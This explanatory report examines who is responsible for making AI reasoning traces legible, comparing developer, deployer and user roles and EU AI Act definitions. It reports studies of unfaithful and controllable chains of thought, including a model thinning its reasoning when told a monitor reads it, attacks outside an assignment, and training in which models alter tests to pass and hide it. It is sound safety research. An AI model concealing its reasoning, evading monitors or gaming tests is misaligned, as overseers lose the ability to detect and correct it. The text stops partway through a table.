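# Who is responsible for making AI reasoning legible, and what can stand in when it cannot be read in full

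## What is a reasoning trace, and who are the developer, the deployer and the user?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. It may include a plan, a calculation, a guess that the model later corrects, or a note on which tool to use next. People use these traces to catch errors, to explain a decision to someone it affects and, after an accident, to work out who was at fault. But they often cannot see the full reasoning, because a company may withhold the trace, the trace may run to many thousands of words, or it may leave out what drove the result. Nobody has settled whether the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or the person who uses that product should be responsible for fixing this.

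The question matters most for AI agents, which act as well as answer. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more "agentic" the better it can pursue complex goals in complex environments, adapt to surprises and work without direct supervision. A chatbot that lists flights to Lisbon is less agentic than a system that receives a date and a budget, searches the airlines' sites and pays for a seat. The chatbot's user can see nearly everything of consequence in the list, while the agent's user receives the message "your flight is booked" after a series of steps that the user did not watch.

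### What an agent leaves behind

Such a chain leaves a reasoning trace, an action log and a final answer. AutoGPT, an early program that wraps a language model so that it can work through a task by itself, illustrates the difference. According to Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), the model takes a high-level goal and then repeatedly produces some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. The reasoning, plan and criticism make up the trace. The action, such as a search request to an airline, goes into the action log, which records the system's tool calls and messages, the approvals it received, and the time of each. The final answer is what the user gets at the end.

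The model writes the trace and the answer, while ordinary software around the model keeps the log, so the trace and the log differ as evidence. If the payment software records a charge at 14:02, the charge took place whether or not the model mentioned it. A line in the trace such as "I compared all six fares" can be wrong, like any other model output. The log, however, shows only which fare the system bought, not why.

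Companies also differ in how much of an agent's activity they can see. Chan and colleagues point out that the company running an agent can generally see all the agent's outputs and in principle all its inputs, though it may choose not to store the inputs, to protect users' privacy. An airline whose site the agent visits sees only the requests it receives. So usually only the company running the agent can have a complete log, and it may not keep one. Agents can also start other agents to do part of the work, so a log that looks complete may cover only the first agent. In early 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had started others.

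When nobody can read the full trace, companies can offer substitutes. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace that the user sees instead of the original. A monitor is a second AI system or program that checks traces or actions and raises an alarm. Compensating measure is the broadest term, and it means a safeguard that people accept in place of an explanation because it serves the same purpose in a different way. For instance, a spending limit protects a user from a ruinous purchase without explaining anything.

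### Legible, auditable, faithful, monitorable

Talk of "transparent" AI tends to run together four properties of these records.

A system's reasoning and actions are legible if the intended reader can follow them easily. They are auditable if an authorised person can later reconstruct what the system did, step by step, and verify the record. Auditability requires less understanding than legibility but a more complete record. A database export with every tool call, parameter and timestamp can be auditable even if a user who opens it has no idea what happened. A paragraph of explanation can be legible without containing the detail an investigator needs to reconstruct events. Legibility also depends on the reader, since an engineer may easily follow a record that a patient or a judge cannot follow at all.

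Faithfulness is how closely a reasoning trace matches the computation that produced the result. Monitorability is how well a person or a program can tell from the trace that the system is doing something relevant, such as breaking a rule. It depends on the behaviour being monitored, so a trace can make one behaviour easy to detect and give no sign of another.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to fill cancelled appointments, and two patients are waiting for the same slot. The log shows that the agent opened both patients' records, gave the slot to patient A at 9:14 and sent A a message. The trace is two short sentences that mention both records and explain that A was chosen for having waited longer. In fact the model picks whichever name is first in the list, which was A's. The clinic can audit this episode, and anyone can read the explanation, but the explanation is unfaithful because waiting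 time played no part in the choice. A monitor checking the trace for unnecessary access to records would work well here, since the trace mentions the records, but one checking for arbitrary treatment of patients would find nothing. The clinic could expose the fault by reversing the list and running the agent again to see whether the slot goes to B.

Other traces may have some of these properties but not all. A long trace in clipped half-sentences may be faithful but too hard for a person to follow, even though a program can pick out the one line that matters.

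### The three parties

Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The developer trains the model, which broadly determines what it can do and how it behaves, including how it reasons. The deployer builds and operates the system on top of the model. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each user's request), connects the model to tools and gives users an interface. The user starts a run of the system and sets its goals.

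Each of them knows something the others may not. The deployer has often tailored the system to one line of work and may understand that work better than the developer or even the user. The user may be best able to monitor certain behaviour while the agent runs. An affected person, such as Patient B in the clinic, has none of these three roles and did not choose to use the system, but its decision or action affects them.

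The white paper's example is a scheduling assistant that an outside company builds with OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer because it developed GPT-4, the underlying model. It is also a deployer because it serves the model and connects it to tools, such as an environment for running code. The outside company is a deployer too, because it designs the user interface, chooses the system prompt and supplies an email template for the invitations. The user is a customer who opens a session and states some scheduling requirements. If the outside company also fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it may share the developer's responsibilities.

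Chan and colleagues define these roles differently. They count as developers whoever builds the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory and planning routines that turn a model into an agent, so the scheduling company is partly a developer. Their deployer is the entity that operates a system and serves it to users, as Microsoft does when it puts OpenAI's systems into its own products. A rule that "developers must keep traces legible" would bind the scheduling company under this definition but might not under OpenAI's. The OpenAI scheme has an advantage here because it separates the firm that shapes how a model reasons from the firm that decides what users see of that reasoning.

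It is easiest to see why the roles matter when something goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user, not living in Japan, who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have blocked any purchase without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let a system with a known record of mistakes make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party can blame another, and in the worst case the blame falls on one that could not reasonably have prevented the loss.

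### The same parties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "deployer" differently. Under the definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The EU deployer is therefore closer to the user in the OpenAI scheme than to the deployer.

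The Act also separates models from systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A firm that buys access to a model and sells an app built on it under its own name has supplied those components, so it is the provider of an AI system. The law firm CMS reads the Act the same way in *General-purpose AI models*, and adds that obligations can then apply to both the provider of the model and the provider of the app.

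| Example | Role in the OpenAI scheme | Role in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, Article 3(3) and (63) |
| Firm that builds an app on a bought-in model and sells it under its own name | Deployer | Provider of an AI system, Article 3(3); also a "downstream provider", Article 3(68) |
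| Hospital whose doctors use the app | User | Deployer, Article 3(4) |
| Private person who uses the app at home | User | Not a deployer; Article 3(4) excludes personal use |
| Patient whom the hospital's use of the app affects | None; an affected person | No definition in Article 3 |

The second row holds often but not always, because the roles depend largely on whose name is on the product. A hospital that commissions an app from a contractor and puts it into service under its own name fits the definition of a provider. Since "putting into service" covers supply for one's own use, the hospital is then both provider and deployer. The Act's preamble does at least acknowledge the people in the last row. The recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13* page notes that the use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer.

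The July 2026 revision of the Act left these definitions of "provider" and "deployer" unchanged. The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, rewrites the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and adds two definitions of company sizes. It also amends Article 25, which covers cases where a new party becomes the provider of a system. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and, where relevant, share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

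### The question that the white paper left open

Shavit and colleagues leave open whether deployers should have to show users an agent's "internal monologue", but they see real benefits in doing so. A user who can read the reasoning may notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, can find the fault afterwards, and can trust the system where it deserves trust. If the deployer also shows what the agent receives from tools and other agents, the user may catch an outsider trying to manipulate the agent. In the cheesecake case, a single line about flights to Japan would have been enough to reveal the mistake, provided that the user read it in time.

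One obstacle to reading a trace is its length. Agents already produced thousands of words per action in 2023, and Shavit and colleagues expected traces to outgrow any user's ability to keep up. They suggest that either the deployer or the user could set up an automated monitor to read them. But then a deployer could comply fully with a duty to disclose without anyone reading the disclosure, and somebody would still have to answer for the monitor's mistakes.

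A misleading trace is worse than a long one because it can give users a false sense of security, as Shavit and colleagues warn. Early experiments found that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write down. A user who would otherwise have checked a booking might read a plausible reason for it and not check. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards does not solve the problem, because the answer is likely to be made up. Researchers can instead probe the model's internal representations, though in 2023 these methods were still at an early stage. Shavit and colleagues also ask whether all agent reasoning should have to be in natural language, since future systems may perform better when they reason in compressed forms that people cannot read.

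Shavit and colleagues come closer to describing a duty when they discuss the action log, which they call a ledger. They write that it may be particularly important for deployers to provide users with one. A ledger slows the system far less than asking for approval before every step. But the user reads it only after the agent has acted, so they add that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse. They also think a user may need the agent's reasoning trace to make sense of the entries.

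Several of their questions concern the developer more than the deployer, such as how to make models reason more legibly and how to get accounts closer to the logic a system actually used. A deployer has limited power over either, because it can show users only the trace that the model produces and the developer releases.

Shavit and colleagues offer the three roles as a mental model. They say in a footnote that they aren't prescribing how to divide responsibility, because the right division may vary with the setting. If a hospital deploys a diagnostic agent, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it. If a company markets the same kind of agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company. They also don't say how firms that share a role should split its duties, although the scheduling assistant in their example has two deployers, one of them OpenAI.

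## Why can a trace not be read in full?

Deployers depend on developers for the trace, so they could not always comply with a rule requiring them to make reasoning readable. Five obstacles are common: the developer may withhold the trace, it may be too long, its language may have drifted from ordinary prose, it may not match the computation behind the answer, or part of the reasoning may never have been written out. Deployers can do a good deal about length. The other obstacles are mostly for developers to address, and even they do not yet know how to guarantee that a trace is faithful or complete.

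### The developer withholds it

The developer's choice to withhold a trace is the simplest obstacle to remove, because the developer already has the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions two reasons for withholding it: rivals could train their own models on the trace, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

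A deployer that builds on such a model gets a reasoning summary at best. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute's findings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI released with the model in September 2026.

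However, releasing every trace could make the traces less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, take no position on whether developers should show traces to users, but they worry that a company whose customers read the raw reasoning would come under pressure to train the model to make that reasoning look safe.

### There is too much of it

Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 runs a day and writes 20,000 words of reasoning in each. At 250 words a minute, one trace takes 80 minutes to read. Reading a full day's traces would take about 1,333 hours, or about 167 people reading for eight hours each without a break. Checking the reasoning would take longer, because the readers would also have to compare it with the action log.

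The deployer has the most control over the volume of reasoning, because it decides how many tasks to give the agent and often how much reasoning effort the model spends on each. A user can help by setting smaller tasks.

The developer could also train the model to write shorter traces, but these leave out evidence. In one set of tests, OpenAI had a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, using only Astra's trace. The second model generally did better when the trace was longer. It did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributes most of that decline to Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty.

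### Its language has drifted from ordinary prose

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding them for right answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that this reward does not depend on whether a person can follow the model's reasoning, so the text may drift away from readable English as developers scale up this kind of training. There are signs that it already has. Davies and Bearman cite research by Schoen and colleagues in which leading models used words in ways unnatural to human readers. They also note that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents included plain-language "translations" alongside the agents' original reasoning.

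Davies and Bearman propose that developers track the drift by publishing a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the scores after researchers calibrate it against human ratings. Each score reflects whether a person with the user's command of the language could follow the reasoning without outside help. The developer reports the mean score across different types of task, counting only traces from tasks that its own model solved. An earlier version of the proposal measured the share of the trace in human language, so a string of English words with no clear meaning could have passed.

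A high legibility score does not show that the reasoning is correct or complete. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore also measure coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Both measures would miss the fault in the clinic example, where the agent's stated reason for giving patient A the slot was not its actual reason. The explanation that A had waited longer is easy to follow, and a person who believed it would also give A the slot.

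Published results are hard to compare because, according to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind reports legibility in line with their 0-to-4 measure, while OpenAI and Anthropic use their own definitions and tests. Google DeepMind describes the traces of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A person can generally understand Astra's raw trace, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and context would explain only some of them. The institute tested single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later steps of a longer task, which would affect agents more than chatbots.

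Only the developer can train a model to write plainly. A deployer can have another model translate the trace, but a mistranslation may read as smoothly as an accurate translation, and users will rarely be able to tell them apart.

### It does not match the computation

A trace can be clear and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens, and no single test detects all three.

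In post-hoc rationalisation, the model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts to write, and the reasoning is a plausible justification for that answer. Researchers look for this with cue tests, in which they add something to the prompt that should not matter, such as a remark that the answer is probably C, and see whether the model switches to C. If it does, and the trace never mentions the remark, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

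Sometimes a model needs to write to reach the answer, but the words do not express what it is working out. Each word it writes gives it another round of computation, which it can use for something unrelated to the word. In a perturbation test, researchers delete a step or insert an error and have the model continue. If a wrong figure in the third line does not change the result, the model was probably not relying on that line.

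A model might also use steganography, hiding information in its choice or order of words so that a reader sees only ordinary prose. In a paraphrase test, researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and give it back to the model. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried something that the reader could not see.

In the best-known cue test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, though both models are now well out of date.

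Emmons, Jenner and colleagues raised an objection to tests of this kind in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They argued that such failures occur when the model could have answered without writing anything, and that the trace becomes informative when a task is hard enough that the model needs it. If so, there is less reason to worry about serious misbehaviour that takes long planning.

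### A trace can be necessary and still leave things out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* and found that it does not always hold. They gave models hard classification tasks, such as diagnosing a thyroid condition from 22 items in a patient's record. They then removed one item, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results across up to 2,000 traces for each version of a record.

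The comparison yields a minimum for how often the item influenced the answer. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs with the correct diagnosis when the record includes the item, and *p*₀ the share when it does not. Then the item influenced at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct answers. Suppose that the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it. *R* is then 10/50, or 20%, so the traces behind the correct answers should give sex as a reason at least 20% of the time. If only 2% of them do, the monitorability score is 2/20, or 0.1. The highest possible score is 1, and anything below that counts as a failure.

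To rule out rationalisation, Bürger and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace, and the failures remained. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never gave either as a reason. Repeating the patient's sex at the start of the trace did not count as giving a reason. The researchers found similar failures for sex and age in a second medical dataset.

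The researchers also tested whether sex affected the answer only at the end, once the necessary reasoning was over. They took traces that the model had written without the item in the record and found the point at which it had settled on an answer. They then added the item to the record, left the reasoning up to that point unchanged, and recomputed only the answer. This reproduced about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning itself, although the written words did not show it.

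The largest model in these experiments has 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless. The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because a model that claimed every item had influenced it would get full marks. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who has to explain a decision to the person it affects, because the method can show that sex influenced at least about a fifth of the correct diagnoses, but not whether it influenced a particular patient's diagnosis.

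Bürger and colleagues still expect a trace to become informative when a behaviour requires the model to spend enough consecutive steps on it. If they are right, a plan to sabotage a computer system is more likely to show up in a trace than a slight bias about a patient's sex.

OpenAI saw something similar in Astra. In a health test built around a patient's opinion, the added cue shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of the cue. Even so, Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the rules.

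No developer can yet promise a faithful trace, but a deployer can run cue tests on its own system without the developer's help. The clinic, for example, would do this by reversing its list of patients.

### Some models can now control what they write

Traces would be even harder to trust if models could shape them at will. Researchers call this ability controllability and measure it by telling a model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. OpenAI ran a suite of such tasks and compared traces of similar length, because long traces are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra obeyed the rule in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. UK AISI's own test found rates of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, although control again weakened as the reasoning got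 longer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Sol's trace still named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so its trace doesn't show how it reached the answer.

Davies and Bearman point out that a model that can control its trace will not necessarily use that ability to hide anything. But in one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, added a message saying that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. Although the message did not ask Astra to conceal anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning in those runs, and some of its successful attacks came with no reasoning at all.

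OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure on Astra by grading the traces themselves, and it found that controllability rose along with the model's ability to work without a trace. Davies and Bearman cite documents in which other developers report smaller changes or none. Anthropic found "slightly increased" controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Claude Mythos Preview, using the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length.

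### Part of the reasoning never becomes text

All of these models do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers and then produce the next one. A result that emerges near the top of the stack cannot go straight back to the bottom for more work, so the model has to write it down as a token and read it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of steps must pass through the text at some point, which is why hard tasks force a model to write out some of its reasoning. But the reasoning it can do in a single pass through the layers does not appear in the trace.

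Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI gave it competition mathematics problems and did not let it reason in writing. The institute measured its time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the figure may be too high if similar problems were in Astra's training data. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer that setting to customers, but it reports that Astra is less likely to put its reasoning into words, and has less need to, even when reasoning is on.

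All three leading developers have now disclosed similar problems. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind, quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the traces legible. Davies and Bearman add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos models. These are mostly the companies' own measurements, made with different methods, so they do not show which company's traces have deteriorated most.

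Astra's design may be part of the explanation, but this is unconfirmed. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, an article in Fortune, treats the report as fact and explains that the model sends its data through the same block of layers several times before writing each word, so it can take several steps of reasoning between words. Studies suggest that this technique can match an ordinary transformer's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, which is a strong commercial reason to use it.

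Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Their reply comes close to an admission, but Davies and Bearman, who followed events into October, write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI also says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its trace.

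Looping may matter less than the headlines suggested. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that it adds computation before each token, as extra layers would, and does not suppress visible reasoning. The model may then need to write fewer intermediate steps, but a larger model would have the same effect. If he is right, a rule against loops would not stop reasoning from moving into the network, because ordinary growth in model size would still move it there.

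Several of the safety researchers in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and he urged Pachocki to lead work on a common technical standard. Kahn also describes Prefix Sliding, a technique in which the model does write its reasoning as text but keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning while discarding much of what lies between.

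Only the developer chooses the model's architecture and training. A deployer can pick a different model or ask for more reasoning effort, which tends to produce a longer trace. A user can do little except refuse to use the system.

### What traces still reveal

People who can read the raw traces still learn a great deal from them. Korbak and colleagues collected cases in which traces revealed misbehavior through lines such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second line could settle a dispute over a lost payment, since it shows that a third party's web page had manipulated the agent.

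Traces also helped investigators after a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

Some of the evidence from Astra itself is encouraging. In UK AISI's simulations of difficult hacking exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute examined a subset of runs that were especially likely to provoke this. In every one, the model discussed the limits of its assignment in the trace, so an investigator could tell that it had not simply overlooked them. In OpenAI's own tests, a monitor with access to the reasoning did substantially better than one with access only to actions. When Astra's traces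 were longer, much of its disadvantage against GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared, though not in every test.

OpenAI also has not found that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside innocent text. It asked the model to do a software job while secretly solving a mathematics problem and hiding the answer in the code. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve these problems. It solved some, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions, and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, caught it every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of Astra evading its monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. UK AISI's time horizon suggests that this range of tasks has grown substantially since GPT-5.6 Sol.

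## What do developers owe, and what do they let others see?

The developer of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra controls both the raw reasoning trace and the training that shapes it. The developer could therefore owe other people access to the reasoning and training that keeps it worth reading. Deployers now get very little access. On training, the leading developers have so far offered voluntary norms and the results of their own tests.

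### What a deployer receives

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for firms that build on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. The deployer receives a summary written by a separate model and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. On recent Claude models, the summary is blank unless the deployer asks for it. The deployer cannot read the encrypted copy but sends it back with the next message, so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Several of the models may refuse if the deployer asks them to write their reasoning into the answer.

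OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in its June 2026 edition, describes a similar arrangement. A deployer can request a summary of the reasoning, though for the latest models it may first have to verify its organisation with OpenAI. Each response also reports how many tokens went to reasoning. In the guide's sample response, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the deployer cannot read 86% of the output it pays for. Gemini models also return an encrypted record for every step of reasoning, and Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that the accompanying summary may be empty.

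Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the trained network, so anyone who runs it produces the trace on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks firms that serve its open-weight gpt-oss models in a common format to return the raw trace unless the request excludes it. The guide says OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its open-weight model R1. In March 2025, DeepSeek's own paid R1 service also returned the trace, according to *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

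| Models and date of the information | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models, June 2026 | No | On request | On request |
| Anthropic's recent Claude models, November 2026 | No | On request | Yes |
| Google's Gemini models, 2026 | No | Optional, may be empty | Yes |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Yes | – | – |
| DeepSeek's R1 service, March 2025 | Yes | – | – |

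Anthropic used to be more open. Its 2025 guide, *extended thinking*, records that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. With the Claude 4 models, the company switched to summaries and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer and finding a 600-character signature instead of the reasoning he expected. He reports that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. If that is still so, a large customer can negotiate for evidence that a small one cannot get.

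Encryption also limits what a deployer can do after an accident. The clinic from the earlier example could save every record it received and give them all to an investigator, but the investigator would still need Anthropic's help to read the reasoning.

### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Developers want to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Their concern is reasonable, because even a small leak can help a rival. Chen and colleagues cite the model s1-32B, which its makers trained on only 1,000 questions with carefully chosen reasoning traces. With an added technique that controls how long the model reasons, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

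Encryption alone did not stop the copying. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before an encrypted block. Anthropic's servers now check that the instructions, tools and earlier messages match the ones that produced the block, and return an error if they don't. The check covers every customer on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened since the end of August 2026 on several others. Honest deployers may need to change software that shortens old messages or swaps tools partway through a conversation. Anthropic also argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

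All of this concerns copying in bulk. A rival wants traces from a wide range of hard problems, so releasing single traces for individual disputes, such as a clinic's dispute over one appointment, would give rivals little, provided that the developer checked who was asking. The check would be necessary because, according to Anthropic, distillers often operate through thousands of fake accounts.

Dangerous content is a weaker reason for withholding everything. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows only summaries "for safety". *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, explains that OpenAI feared the model would learn to leave out its "bad thoughts" if the company policed the trace during training. OpenAI therefore left the trace unpoliced, so it can contain unsafe material. This is a reason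 to keep instructions for making weapons away from the public, but it does not explain why a clinic cannot see how an agent filled its cancelled appointments. A developer could screen traces and withhold only the dangerous ones, although screening costs money and sometimes fails.

Korbak and colleagues also worry that an audience for the trace creates pressure to make it look good. In its *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitoring chains of thought, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, declines to recommend public disclosure so that developers do not feel pressed to "sanitize" the reasoning. But the harm occurs only if the developer responds by training the trace to look better. A company could publish traces and promise not to do that, though outsiders would find the promise hard to check. The worry is therefore some reason not to show traces to everyone, but a much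 weaker reason not to show them in confidence to a deployer or an investigator, who would have no reason to complain that the reasoning was untidy.

OpenAI's own practice suggests that it hides reasoning mainly to prevent copying. It lets anyone who runs the gpt-oss models see their traces, even though these can also contain dangerous text that people will read, but it protects the reasoning of the models it sells. Competition can also lead developers to show more. Chen and colleagues recall that ChatGPT began to display some of o1's reasoning only after DeepSeek had shown its users what looked like R1's full trace.

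### What a summary loses

Sometimes the summary is missing, as UK AISI found with Astra. Deployers had run into this problem before. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a respondent called the omission "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools. In another thread there, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that concise summaries were coming back empty on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Omitting summaries when the model has tools is the more serious fault for accountability, because agents need tools to act, and those are the runs that deployers most need to understand.

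When a summary does arrive, it is harder to find out what it leaves out. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but its guide gives no measurements to support this. When o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model, Asimov's Addendum complained that no tool existed for assessing how faithful summaries were to the full trace. Deployers cannot build one for a closed model, because they never see the full trace.

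A developer could easily compare how well a monitor works with raw traces and with summaries. It could take 100 runs in which an agent is known to have broken a rule, and give the same monitor first the raw traces and then only the summaries. If the monitor caught 90 violations from the traces and 60 from the summaries, a deployer would know that relying on summaries meant missing a third of the violations the monitor could catch from the traces.

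Summaries can also keep a deployer from noticing that the trace is becoming steadily harder to read, because the summarising model writes ordinary prose even when the original is full of compressed phrases.

### Access according to who is asking

Chen and colleagues propose that access depend on the type of user. Academic researchers would get the full raw trace, along with information such as the model's confidence scores. In return, they would remove personal information, accept ethics reviews for sensitive subjects, and agree not to redistribute or sell the data.

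Businesses would buy restricted access under licences, with higher prices for high-impact uses. Independent audits, request limits and digital watermarks would help catch leaks, and a business that broke the terms could be fined up to 200% of its licence fee. The general public would get a short step-by-step account in plain language, with a prominent warning not to rely on it for medical, financial or legal decisions unless a qualified expert has verified it.

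The plan rightly allows for the different needs of researchers and the public. But it sorts people by who they are, while the need for a trace often depends on what has happened. A small firm may not need raw reasoning until its agent sends a payment to the wrong account. The pricing also works against safety, since a start-up with a medical tool would pay more for access precisely because its mistakes could do more harm. The plan has no tier for patients who are affected by the tool but don't use it themselves.

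A more basic problem with the public version is that editing it can remove evidence of bias. Chen and colleagues want developers to prune repetitive reasoning, simplify it, and flag "ambiguous or biased logic for revision". Suppose a raw trace shows an agent passing over a patient because of her age. If the developer revises that passage before the patient sees it, she gets a more readable account without the evidence of discrimination.

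The licences might not stop copying either. If 1,000 good traces can noticeably improve a rival's model, the rival may decide the improvement is worth a fine of twice the licence fee. The proposal is more useful as an argument for something between full publication and complete secrecy than as a finished set of rules.

### How rewards teach a model to keep quiet

Access to a trace is of little use if training has made the trace uninformative. Developers can cause this by trying to improve a model's behaviour. Davies and Bearman cite Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) for the finding that penalising particular content in a trace pressures the model to hide its bad intentions while continuing the behaviour.

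Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard programming task and earns 1 point each time the tests pass. Two honest attempts fail. In the other two, the model alters the tests so that they pass, but only one of the two traces mentions this. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Now suppose the developer adds a monitor that reads the trace and deducts 1 point for any mention of cheating.

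| Attempt | Points without monitor | Compared with average | Points with monitor | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
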